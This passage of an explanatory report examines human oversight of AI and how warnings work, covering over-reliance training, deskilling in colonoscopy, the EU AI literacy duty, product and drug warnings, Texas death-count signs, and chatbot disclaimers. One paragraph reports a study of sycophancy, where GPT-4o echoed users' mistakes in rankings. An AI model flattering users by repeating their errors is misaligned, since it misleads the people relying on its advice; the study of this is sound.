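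The 76 trained pupils accepted 52% of the vague prompts, compared with 67% for the 40 untrained pupils. After accepting a vague prompt, trained pupils asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for untrained pupils. Their final answers averaged 11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3. The school assigned whole classes by timetable rather than at random, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test, so the groups may have differed from the start. The workshop probably changed how pupils questioned the chatbot, but it is less certain that it caused the small gain in scores.

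The difference between the two results may lie in what the pupils practised. A text about limitations can make people doubt everything the system produces, including its correct answers. TRR 318, a German research centre, describes experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which urging people to be sceptical of an AI system's advice tended to worsen their performance. But Puppart and Aru cite an experiment in which a short text reduced over-reliance by warning that the system did worse on unfamiliar data, which told people when to doubt it.

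Using a system better also does not guarantee better decisions. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, trained 60 adults to work with GPT-4o to rank items for survival in an emergency. All of them learned about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, and about half also watched a video on countering it, for example by leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt. With that extra training, the model became less likely to repeat a user's mistakes in the same position on the list. But it carried over just as many mistakes in total, and the final rankings were no more accurate.

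As with other training, questionnaires are a poor guide to whether AI training has worked. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), American adults who role-played a model's training reported higher AI literacy than a control group. But Clerc and colleagues found that pupils' descriptions of their own skills did not predict how they used the chatbot or how well they did. *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, from Neuroscience News, reports a study in which users who knew more about AI overestimated their performance more. An employer would learn more by including a few wrong answers in a practice session and counting how many people catch them.

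Knowing the subject offers some protection against AI errors, but people working in their own field can still make many mistakes when the AI is wrong. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public judged teaching decisions with the help of AI labels. When the label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time, compared with 76% for the public.

### Losing the skill needed to check

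An operator can check a system only if she can still do some of the work without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied whether doctors kept this ability in Polish clinics that had introduced AI for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The software helps doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The researchers compared examinations done without AI before and after the clinics began using it routinely.

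Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations before the change and in 22.4% afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) (HMP Global Learning Network). The study covered more than 1,400 colonoscopies by experienced staff (Hospital + Healthcare, *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?*, 2025). Romańczyk told Fortune that the result was a surprise and speculated that over-reliance on AI was partly responsible (Rogelberg, 2025).

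The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time, such as the doctors' workload or the kind of patient they examined without AI. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex did not remove the effect. By contrast, the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a different study, by Okumura and colleagues, as a reassuring sign that doctors can learn from detection software. Both effects are plausible. A doctor who searches first and then sees what the software has marked gets feedback on every examination, while one who waits for the mark gets no practice in searching.

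Evidence from outside medicine also suggests that relying on AI can weaken people's own skills. AInauten's *Over-reliance on chatbots can diminish critical-thinking skills, study finds* describes an MIT study of 67 people who judged over four weeks whether headlines and images were real. AI assistance made them 21% more likely to judge correctly, but by the fourth week their unaided performance on new images had dropped by 15.3%.

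The loss of skill may be limited to the part of the work that the software takes over. In one experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave students aids that did different amounts of the work, then took the aids away. Students whose aid had made the repairs did not improve at stabilising the system by hand, while those who had made the repairs themselves did. All the students could still diagnose faults. This result supports using software that leaves some of the work to the operator, although the students had used the aids for only a few hours.

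An operator who may have to take over from an AI system needs regular practice without it. Switching off the AI for real patients would deny them its benefits, so a hospital could use recorded cases with known outcomes instead. It could also compare each person's results from year to year, which would show a decline in skill before the system failed and that person had to take over.

### The EU's AI literacy duty

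Article 4 of the EU AI Act makes AI training a legal duty for providers and deployers. It originally required them to ensure, as far as they could, that staff and others operating AI systems on their behalf had sufficient AI literacy, meaning the knowledge and skills to use AI and recognise its risks. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing this requirement with encouragement, as Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* explains.

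The final amendment weakened the duty. Organisations must still take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that each person reaches a particular level, as AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains. The EU published the regulation containing this amendment on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and it took effect three days later.

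An employer can therefore comply by providing suitable training even if some staff learn little from it. A duty to guarantee every employee a level of skill would have been unrealistic and might have led employers to set very easy tests. But a duty to take measures gives them little reason to find out whether the measures work. Evidence of what organisations do to comply is scarce, and attendance records would not show whether anyone had become better at catching errors.

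The act is more specific for deployers of high-risk systems, who must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules for uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027.

### When the system outperforms its operator

Some AI systems now do better alone than with a trained person in charge. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan that 58 doctors completed. Those using a language model scored 71.4% on written cases, compared with 42.6% for those without one. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) had already found in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* that a model alone outperformed doctors, whether or not they used it. Medical Economics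 reports that, across studies, adding a human checker lowered performance when the AI was better than the human.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a system is wrong in a proportion *e* of cases. Its operator overrides a proportion *d* of the wrong outputs and a proportion *f* of the correct ones. If every override turns a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse, her overrides improve accuracy only when *e* × *d* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*, or:

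*d* ÷ *f* > (1 − *e*) ÷ *e*

| System's error rate | How many times likelier she must be to override a wrong output than a correct one |
|---|---|
| 25% | 3 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 99 |

If a system is right 95% of the time, an operator who catches 80% of its errors and wrongly overrides 10% of its correct outputs will correct 40 errors in 1,000 cases but introduce 95, so accuracy falls to 89.5%.

Many people can't tell good AI advice from bad well enough to gain by overriding it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with AI advice that was right 75% of the time, participants overrode 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice. Because correct advice was three times as common as wrong advice, they needed to override wrong advice at three times the rate just to match the accuracy of always following it. Their rate was only 1.4 times as high. They were right in about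 64% of trials, compared with 75% if they had always followed the advice. Richer displays of the advice changed how often participants followed it but did not help them tell good advice from bad.

General training in scepticism is therefore likely to do harm when the system is much better than its operator, but training can still help with known weaknesses. If the deterioration model is wrong for 30% of some group of patients, a nurse needs a ratio of only 2.3 to improve on it for that group, even if she should usually trust it for other patients. It is easier for her to learn which patients belong to that group than to outperform the model on everyone.

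The formula also treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they rarely are. An unnecessary examination takes the nurse a few minutes, while a missed bleed may kill the patient, so she should examine patients far more readily than the table implies. The case for overriding is weaker when both mistakes are serious, as when a doctor must choose between two risky operations.

Training can also prepare a clinician for faults outside the model's reasoning. The software may be using yesterday's blood results or another patient's pulse, and she can discover this at the bedside even if she is no better than the model at predicting which patients will deteriorate.

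## How warnings work and what they have achieved on products, medicines and roads

A warning label or sign can reach people whom nobody trains, such as people who buy drain cleaner, often just as they face the hazard. But it has room for only a few words, and usually nobody checks whether people have read and understood them.

### The stages a warning must pass

The psychologist Michael Wogalter and his colleagues developed the standard account of how a warning works, the communication-human information processing model. A source, such as a manufacturer, sends a message through a channel, such as a label. *A Communication–Human Information Processing (C–HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace* (Conzola and Wogalter, 2001) describes the stages that must then occur in the person who receives it. The table applies these stages to the notice beside the deterioration score, which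 tells nurses that the score is less reliable for patients on beta blockers.

| Stage | What the nurse must do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Notice the warning and read it | It is in small grey type on a crowded screen |
| Comprehension | Understand it | She doesn't know which drugs are beta blockers |
| Beliefs and attitudes | Accept that the danger is real | The score has been right for every such patient she remembers |
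| Motivation | Decide that acting is worth the effort | An examination takes ten minutes and four patients are waiting |
| Behaviour | Examine the patient | A colleague calls her away |

As with training, the losses multiply. If 80% of those remaining pass each of the five stages, only 33% act (0.8^5).

The same arithmetic shows which stage to work on. Suppose 80% of people get through each of four stages, but only 20% get through the motivation stage. Then about 8% act (0.8^4 × 0.2). A brighter label that everybody notices would raise this to only 10%, whereas halving the time an examination takes might do much more.

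These percentages are invented, and real readers don't always go through the stages in order. Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson note in *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (2002) that a familiar warning can remind people of a hazard even when they barely look at it.

### Wording and placement

Large bold print, strong contrast, colour and borders help people notice a warning. Position matters too. In one experiment that Wogalter and colleagues cite, 98% of participants noticed a warning attached to the filing cabinet they were working with.

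They recommend that a warning have four parts: a signal word such as "danger", the hazard, its consequences, and what to do about it. "Severe lung injury can result" works better than a vague statement that the product could injure someone. The hospital's notice describes a weakness in the score but leaves out the consequences and what to do. A fuller version would be: "Warning: this score can miss internal bleeding in patients on beta blockers. Missed bleeding can kill. Examine the patient even if the score is low."

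Designers can test whether people understand a symbol before they print it. The American standard requires 85% of the public to understand it, and the international one 67%. But understanding is only the second stage. Wogalter and colleagues observed in 2002 that hardly anyone had tested whether warnings already in use worked. Many studies ask people how hazardous a label makes a product seem, or whether they would comply, because watching what they do is expensive and sometimes dangerous.

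### Attention, memory and behaviour

Three meta-analyses have pooled the experiments on product warnings. Andrews (2011) summarises the first two in *Warnings and Disclosures*, a chapter in a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guide. Cox and colleagues (1997) combined 15 studies with 79 experimental conditions and found that warnings increased safe behaviour among both students and other people. Compliance varied widely, and in a few studies the warning backfired. Argo and Main (2004) found that vivid warnings and warnings on the product itself attracted more attention, but none of the features they examined improved comprehension.

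The largest of the three is in Purmehdi's *Two Essays on Customer Protection Initiatives* (2016) and also appeared as a journal article in 2017. It covers 243 results from 66 papers and separates labels about using a product safely, such as "wear gloves", from labels that urge people to cut down or stop, as on cigarettes and alcohol. The table gives the average correlation between the warning and each outcome, where 0 means no effect and 1 means a perfect relationship.

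| Outcome | Safe-use labels | Labels to cut down or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Comprehension | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Recall | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Judgement | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Behaviour | 0.39 | 0.18 |

The two kinds of label attract similar attention, and people remember them about equally well, but safe-use labels have about twice the effect on behaviour. In two groups of equal size, one with a label and one without, where half of all the people act safely, a correlation of 0.39 would mean that about 70% act safely with the label and 30% without it. A correlation of 0.18 would mean 59% and 41%.

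Purmehdi suggests several reasons for the gap. Someone who ignores a warning about a caustic chemical may feel the burn at once, while a smoker may wait decades for harm that might never come. People who heed a warning to wear gloves can also go on using the chemical, whereas smokers who heed an anti-smoking label have to give up cigarettes, so the label may make them defensive.

Effects on safe use do not shrink from stage to stage as the multiplication might suggest. This doesn't refute the model, because many of the studies measured different stages in different people, and the correlations don't measure the share of people who pass each stage. But it does mean that recall is a poor guide to behaviour, since two labels that people remember equally well can differ greatly in how much they change what people do.

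The behaviour figures probably overstate how much warnings change what people do. Purmehdi's behaviour category includes intentions, such as how likely smokers think they are to quit, as well as observed actions. Many of the results also compare a better label with a worse one instead of with no label. Across all outcomes, the presence of a label had an average correlation of 0.24.

Results also vary very widely around the average. For behaviour, plausible results for an individual study range from −0.30 to 0.88, so a particular warning might work extremely well or make people behave less safely.

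### The antidepressant warning

Some of the strongest warnings are on medicines. In 2003 the FDA advised that antidepressants might be linked to suicidal thoughts and behaviour in people under 18. In October 2004 it ordered a boxed warning, the most serious kind a US drug label can carry, and in 2007 it extended this to young adults. The FDA intended the warning to make doctors watch these patients more closely, not to stop them prescribing the drugs.

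The warning had a solid basis in short-term trials. *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians* quotes the FDA's analysis, which found that suicidal thoughts or behaviour were 1.95 times as common in young people on antidepressants as in those on a placebo (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.98). But *Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors and suicidality in children and young adults* points out that no one in the trials died by suicide, so the trials couldn't show whether the drugs raise or lower the number of suicides, particularly over a longer period.

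Antidepressant prescribing fell in the United States and several European countries within two years of the warnings. *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (2024), a systematic review led by Stephen Soumerai of Harvard, found 34 studies of outcomes after the warnings and included the 11 it judged well enough designed. The Hospitalist reports that visits to doctors for depression fell by 20% to 40% and antidepressant use by 20% to 50%. Suicides and poisonings with psychiatric drugs rose abruptly.

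Soumerai and colleagues think the warnings may have frightened both doctors and young people, according to Healio's *Youth suicide risk rose after FDA warned about antidepressants* (2024). The fall in visits supports this, because it suggests that some patients stopped seeing a doctor instead of switching to another treatment. The warnings were intended to make doctors monitor patients more closely, but HMP Global Learning Network notes that only one of the studies looked at whether they did. Soumerai concludes that the warnings may now do more harm than good.

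Other researchers dispute the link to suicide. In *Duty to Warn*, Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020) argue that the trials justified the warning, and they criticise research that attributes deaths to it. The Australian study criticises an influential paper by Gibbons and colleagues that linked a 22% drop in prescriptions to a rise in youth suicide. Gibbons and colleagues' paper was ecological, which means it compared totals for whole populations, so it can't show whether the young people who died would otherwise have taken the drugs.

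The review's studies are harder to dismiss, because an abrupt change just after a warning is less likely to come from slow social trends. They still can't rule out another cause that began at the same time. Poisonings are also an imperfect measure of suicide attempts, since some are accidental. Earlier research outside the United States has had mixed results, according to the Japanese study *Impact of class-level labelling change on prescriptions of antidepressants for adolescents*.

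Both sides could be partly right. A drug can increase suicidal thoughts in the first weeks and still prevent deaths later, so an accurate warning could still lead to more deaths. The fall in prescribing is much better established than the effect on suicide. It also fits a general weakness of warnings, that people may choose the easiest response instead of the intended one. A worried doctor can quickly decide not to prescribe, but close monitoring takes repeated appointments.

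### Death counts on Texas highways

In August 2012, Texas began displaying the year's road death count on electronic highway signs, with messages such as "1669 deaths this year on Texas roads". Officials hoped the numbers would shock people into driving carefully. *Can behavioral interventions be too salient?* (Hall and Madsen, 2020) found that crashes increased instead.

A simple comparison would be misleading, because highway departments tend to display such messages when there is no crash or traffic jam to report, which is when roads are safer. Texas, however, displayed the count only during the week before each monthly meeting of the state's transport commission, so the timing did not depend on road conditions.

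Hall and Madsen counted crashes on the stretch of road after each of 886 signs. For each stretch, they compared campaign weeks with other weeks in the same month, matching the hour and day of the week. For example, they compared crashes between 2 and 3 p.m. on Thursday 18 July 2013, in a campaign week, with crashes at that hour on the other Thursdays that July. They also subtracted any difference between the week before a meeting and other weeks in the two and a half years before the campaign, in case that week was always more dangerous.

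According to the version published in *Science*, *Can behavioral interventions be too salient?* (2022), campaign weeks had 1.35% more crashes over the 10 kilometres after a sign. This understates the effect of the message, because signs often carried other messages during campaign weeks and sometimes displayed the count outside them. The correction works roughly like this:

effect of displaying the count ≈ effect of a campaign week ÷ increase in the share of time signs displayed it

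The published estimate is that displaying the count increases crashes by 4.5%. The two figures imply that the count was displayed for about 30 percentage points more of the time during campaign weeks (1.35 ÷ 4.5 = 0.30). The paper compares the effect to raising the speed limit by 3 to 5 miles per hour. In their working paper, Hall and Madsen estimate that the displays cause about 2,600 more crashes and 16 more deaths a year in Texas.

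Two checks support the view that the messages caused the increase in crashes. Crashes did not rise on the road leading up to the signs, where drivers had not yet seen the message, and there was no similar pattern before the campaign began. Crashes rose across the state during campaign weeks, so the signs did not merely move crashes from one place to another. Drivers were no safer in the days afterwards.

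Hall and Madsen attribute the harm to the message taking up attention that drivers need for the road. The harm increased with the number of deaths displayed and was greatest in January, just before the count reset. It was concentrated on busy, complex stretches of highway. Multi-vehicle crashes rose but single-vehicle crashes did not, which fits small lapses such as drifting out of a lane. When the count was low or the road was simple, the message seemed to help or make no difference.

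Cardazzi (2021), in *Messaging and Driving*, offers another explanation based on road signs in Virginia. Safety slogans there were no more dangerous than the usual travel times and toll prices. But signs that switched between several pages of text were associated with 1.5% more crashes in 2019 and 2% to 4% slower traffic nearby. This suggests the effort of reading may be the problem, whatever the message.

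The Virginia study's slogans were mostly of the "Buckle Up" kind and did not shock drivers with a death toll, so the study is not a failed replication. Page changes can't easily explain why crashes in Texas rose with the number of deaths displayed. Page changes and the shock of the death toll may both be at work, and both involve distraction. A direct replication would need another state to vary when it displays the count. Hall and Madsen wrote to all 28 states that used such messages, proposing further research, but had received no replies when The Gazette interviewed Madsen.

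### Habituation and false alarms

The Texas signs attracted too much attention, but more often people pay less and less attention to a warning as they see it repeatedly. This is called habituation, and it can happen even when the warning is always true. False alarms, by contrast, give people a reason to disbelieve the next warning. Habituation therefore acts mainly on the attention stage, and false alarms mainly on the belief stage.

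Hospital prescribing software can miss dangerous prescriptions and flag safe ones. Suppose a system checks 1,000 prescriptions, of which 5 are dangerous, and flags 4 of those along with about 100 safe ones. Only about one alert in 26 is real, so a doctor who judged every alert correctly would still override about 96% of them. A high override rate therefore doesn't prove that doctors are careless. It is more useful to measure how many of the real alerts they override.

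If the doctor tires of the alerts and reads only one in ten, she will catch an average of 0.4 dangerous prescriptions. Suppose the hospital then restricts alerts to the most serious drug combinations, and the system flags 3 dangerous prescriptions and 10 safe ones. If she now reads eight alerts in ten, she will catch an average of 2.4 dangerous prescriptions, six times as many, although the software misses one more. The gain depends on her attention recovering, which the hospital would have to measure.

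| | Before the redesign | After the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 104 | 13 |
| Real dangers among them | 4 | 3 |
| Override rate of a doctor who judges perfectly | 96% | 77% |
| Share of alerts the doctor reads | 10% | 80% |
| Dangerous prescriptions caught | 0.4 | 2.4 |

Browser warnings have a similar problem. A browser may show a full-page warning because it can't confirm a website's identity, but the cause is often an expired certificate rather than an attack. When a user clicks past the warning and the site works, she concludes that such warnings mean nothing. If an attacker does steal her password, she may not find out for months, so she gets almost no feedback on her mistakes.

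One remedy is to make the unsafe choice harder, for instance by hiding the link to the site behind an extra click. A hospital can also require a doctor to type a reason before she overrides an alert. These measures work partly by obstructing people, not just by informing them. But if most alerts are false, doctors will learn to type anything that closes the box.

Another remedy is to vary the warning. Wogalter and Brelsford found that people learned more about the hazards of alcohol from labels that rotated between several messages than from a single label. Rotation can slow habituation but won't restore trust in a system that is usually wrong.

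Researchers have had trouble measuring how quickly people habituate to warnings. Purmehdi found no clear effect of exposure frequency in either direction (correlation 0.12, confidence interval just below 0 to 0.23), and the available studies used either very low or very high frequencies. Hall and Madsen cite research in which households had largely got used to reports on their energy use after receiving four. Yet Texas drivers continued to crash more in campaign weeks than in other weeks for five years. The number on the signs kept changing and appeared for only a week at a time, which may have kept it noticeable. A message can also continue to distract people long after it stops persuading them.

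### When warnings change behaviour

People are much more likely to heed a warning when complying takes little effort. *IE 2001 Product Recall* (2001) describes an experiment in which a sign saying that a door was broken and could injure people had virtually no effect unless another door was a few feet away. Signs about eye injuries at racquetball courts led more players to wear goggles, but only when the goggles were right beside the court.

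Andrews reports that Argo and Main's meta-analysis found the opposite, with higher compliance when complying took more effort. The experiments deserve more weight on this point because they varied the effort while keeping the hazard the same. In a comparison between studies, the products whose warnings take the most effort to follow may also be the most dangerous, which gives people a stronger reason to comply.

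Warnings also work better when they tell people what to do about an immediate hazard. Hall and Madsen cite road studies in which signs about fog or slippery surfaces made drivers slow down. A sign showing the statewide death toll gives drivers nothing specific to do, and neither does the line under a chatbot's answers saying that it can make mistakes.

Social influence and earlier publicity may also make warnings more effective. Purmehdi found a correlation of 0.33 for social influence, such as having someone else in the room, and 0.49 for warnings that also appeared in advertising. These are among the largest effects in the analysis, but they rest on only five and six results respectively.

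For the hospital, these findings favour a warning that appears only when a patient on beta blockers has a low score and the nurse has not examined the patient recently. The warning should tell the nurse to examine the patient and include a single button to book a time. The hospital could introduce it on a randomly chosen half of its wards and compare how many of these patients nurses examine in the two halves.

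## Warnings and notices on AI systems

AI systems carry four kinds of message that inform or alert people without removing the hazard. A standing disclaimer is the same for every output, like the "can make mistakes" line under a chatbot's answers. An answer-specific warning marks one output as doubtful. An AI notice tells people that they are dealing with a machine. A supervisory alert prompts the person in charge to act, like a car alarm that sounds when the driver looks away from the road. At the hospital, these could be, in the same order, small print under every deterioration score, a flag beside one patient's score, a sentence in the patient's admission letter, and an alarm that sounds until the nurse responds.

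Disclaimers and flags are useful only if they help people reject incorrect advice while still following correct advice. People who just trust the system less will reject both, so a trial has to measure how often people follow each kind.

### Standing disclaimers

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested this warning on 186 medical students. In each of three cases, the students chose between two diagnoses and then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, in favor of the other one. Students who saw the warning switched diagnoses 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who did not.

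The trial's results are less conclusive than its title suggests. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have halved the odds of switching or more than doubled them. The students gave the advice about half the weight that people gave to advice in earlier research, so there was little trust for the warning to reduce. Because the researchers deliberately made every case ambiguous, the trial can't show whether the warning helped students reject wrong advice specifically.

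Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) distinguished right advice from wrong in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*. Their experiment, presented at a conference in 2025, had 400 participants in four groups. Everyone answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. For one group, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it.

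On the logic questions, the reminder seemed to make people more selective. They followed wrong advice 44% of the time, compared with 56% in the group without a reminder, and right advice 71% of the time, compared with 66%. On the jar task, people with the reminder moved their answers a smaller share of the way towards the advice, but they were not significantly better at telling good advice from bad.

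The result for the logic questions is promising, but the evidence is weak. It rests on two questions and roughly 100 pieces of wrong advice per group, and testing three interventions on two tasks made it more likely that one would appear to work by chance. The groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly. Participants also saw the reminder only four times, too few for habituation to set in, whereas a regular chatbot user may see its disclaimer thousands of times. Bo and colleagues doubt that the effect would last.

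*The Transparency Trap* (2026) also reports that disclaimers were ineffective, but it adds little to these two trials because it relies on self-ratings by 52 mostly young, highly educated people.

One reason for the weak results may be that people already know what a general disclaimer warns them about. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans, in which 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Respondents disliked general warnings and preferred guidance on checking the results. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) concludes that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures it examined. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail look more promising, but few studies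 have tested them.

### The same words for very different models

A disclaimer that fits every model can't show a user how careful to be with the one she is using. Two equally knowledgeable models can differ in how often they guess instead of answering "I don't know."

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. On the remaining 40, one guesses wrongly 60% of the time and the other 5% of the time.

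| | Guesses 60% of the time | Guesses 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 24 | 2 |
| Admissions that it doesn't know | 16 | 38 |
| Share of its answers that are wrong | 29% | 3% |

The warning "can make mistakes" is true of both models, but a user of the first has far more reason to check its answers. These figures are invented, but a provider could measure the real ones for its own model. It could then replace the general warning with an error rate for the type of question being asked, such as questions about drug doses, and update that rate with each new version.

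### The disappearance of medical disclaimers

Chatbots used to include some warnings in their answers, especially on medical topics. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to 17 language models, three times each. They counted an answer as having a disclaimer only if the model stated that it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The average disclaimer rate was 26.3% for models released in 2022, 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

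The trend is clear, but its steepness depends on which models the researchers included. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Among the 2024 models, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%. Advice to see a doctor did not count as a disclaimer, so a model could stop giving disclaimers and still advise people to see a doctor. The researchers also accessed the models through the interface for software developers, which would not show a permanent disclaimer on a chatbot's website.

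On the written questions, disclaimers were uncommon for some topics where a mistake can be deadly. Across all the models, they appeared in 12.6% of answers about mental health but only 4.8% of those about emergencies and 2.5% of those about drug safety and interactions.

Sharma and colleagues report a similar fall for medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the second figure does not match their own results. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin photographs. Averaging these with the near-zero rates of the other three models from 2025 gives about 10%. Disclaimers on images, unlike those on written answers, were more common when the risk was high, as with suspicious mammograms. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the study describes only the early 2025 market.

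In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn suggests a commercial motive, telling O'Donnell that removing disclaimers makes people worry less about false medical advice and use the product more. Developers may instead have seen less need for caution as the models improved. On images, the more accurate models gave fewer disclaimers, but this fits either explanation. The study did not measure whether patients acted differently without the disclaimers, and the trials of standing disclaimers give little reason to expect a large effect.

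### Warnings tied to one answer

A warning on a single answer could work better, because it shows the user when to check. It only works if a signal can separate wrong answers from right ones and the user understands that signal.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) shows that people's ability to catch an AI model's mistakes depends heavily on the signal they get. The study used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person who can't see the board tells an AI model which piece to place. The 210 British adults who took part read the exchanges and decided whether to accept each move or step in. When they saw only the model's original messages, they accepted 79% of right moves and 78% of wrong ones, so they could not tell the two apart.

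Adding a precise description of the piece the model had placed cut acceptance of wrong moves to 57% and left acceptance of right moves at 79%. The researchers then added expressions of doubt to about half of the wrong moves, using their knowledge of the correct answers. Acceptance fell to 36% for wrong moves and 74% for right moves.

No real system can identify which of its answers are wrong. When the study placed the same expressions of doubt according to the model's own uncertainty, people accepted 50% of wrong moves and 60% of right ones. These rates were 7 percentage points lower for wrong moves and 19 points lower for right moves than with the plain description. The model's uncertainty identified errors no better than chance on these moves, so the study tested warnings based on a bad signal rather than warnings in general. Participants also only stated what they would do, and had no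 live partner.

A slightly better signal might not be enough. In a wider test of three models, including GPT-5.5, Poelitz and colleagues calculated that a rule based on the model's uncertainty would flag 57% to 68% of wrong moves, but also 41% to 48% of right ones. If a system that is right 95% of the time had a flag that performed at the best end of both ranges, 1,000 answers would produce 34 correct flags and about 390 false alarms. Only about one flag in twelve would mark a wrong answer, and users would soon learn to ignore the flags.

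*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested uncertainty displays on 192 Americans, who each answered eight hard medical questions. The model got four of them wrong, and participants could follow its links or search the web. One group saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer. Another saw shading on each word, darker where the model was less certain. Neither display made people more selective about when to agree with the model, and the shading increased agreement overall. An answer with little shading may look as if someone has checked it.

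The table compares how often people followed the AI in these experiments. The groups within an experiment are comparable, but the experiments used different tasks and measures.

| Experiment | What people saw | Followed when wrong | Followed when right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bo and colleagues, logic questions | No warning | 56% | 66% |
| | Standing disclaimer | 44% | 71% |
| Poelitz and colleagues | Description of the move | 57% | 79% |
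| | Description, with doubt placed using the correct answers | 36% | 74% |
| | Description, with doubt placed by the model's own uncertainty | 50% | 60% |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | No uncertainty display | 47% | 82% |
| | One score for the whole answer | 56% | 77% |
| | Shading on each word | 58% | 88% |

The rise from 47% to 56% could be due to chance, and another estimate in the same paper gives 52% instead of 47%, so the rise doesn't show that the score did harm. The answers came from GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was often confident when wrong. A better-calibrated model might have given people a more useful score.

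A third group in that study saw the answer broken into steps, each with its own uncertainty. They clicked on links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without an uncertainty display, and searched the web less. Their answers were no more accurate. People can apparently rely on a detailed uncertainty display instead of checking the answer.

Users also disagree about what "confidence" means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight people. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from its source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already double-checked, so she didn't need to. In the paper's experiment, 5,151 American adults each rated one chatbot answer for accuracy. Answers marked high-confidence averaged 3.77 out of 5, and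 those marked low-confidence averaged 3.62. The labels had this small effect whether the answer was right or wrong. The experiment measured opinions and did not ask anyone to act on the answer.

Information that makes an answer easier to check has worked better than a statement of doubt. The description of the puzzle piece is one example. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also found that clickable sources made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, while explanations made them rely more on both. An explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, whereas a source lets the reader compare the answer with something outside it.

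Warnings can also draw on evidence from outside the model. The traffic lights that helped AI-trained doctors did not depend on the first model's own estimate of its confidence. For the deterioration score, a simpler signal is the audit's finding that the score often fails for patients on beta blockers. The hospital can flag those patients whatever the model's confidence.

### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

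An AI notice concerns the identity of the system rather than the quality of its answers. Three recent laws require one:

| Law | In force since | What users must be told |
|---|---|---|
| New York's law on AI companions | November 2025 | That they are not talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours in a continuing conversation |
| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | That the chatbot is AI, if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human; known minors also get a reminder, with a suggestion to take a break, at least every three hours |
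| Article 50 of the EU AI Act | August 2026 | That they are dealing with AI, by the first interaction, unless this is obvious |

The two American laws cover companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. Both laws also require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Article 50 covers any AI system that interacts directly with people, but it doesn't require repeated reminders. It also has rules for making AI-generated content identifiable.

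A notice protects people who would otherwise believe that a person was writing, but its value is less clear for those who knowingly chose an AI companion. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue in an opinion paper that repeated reminders may fail or do harm, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. The reminders are supposed to stop people from growing attached, but studies find that people in relationships with chatbots become attached even though they already know the chatbots aren't human. Some confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge or tease them, and confiding makes people feel closer to it.

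Reminding a lonely person that a chatbot is not real could harm her if it is the only companion who seems to support her. The researchers fear that, in the most extreme case, a user may think of suicide as a way to join the chatbot. One young person expressed a similar wish in a final message before dying by suicide. The message shows that the idea can occur to someone in distress, but not that a reminder would cause it.

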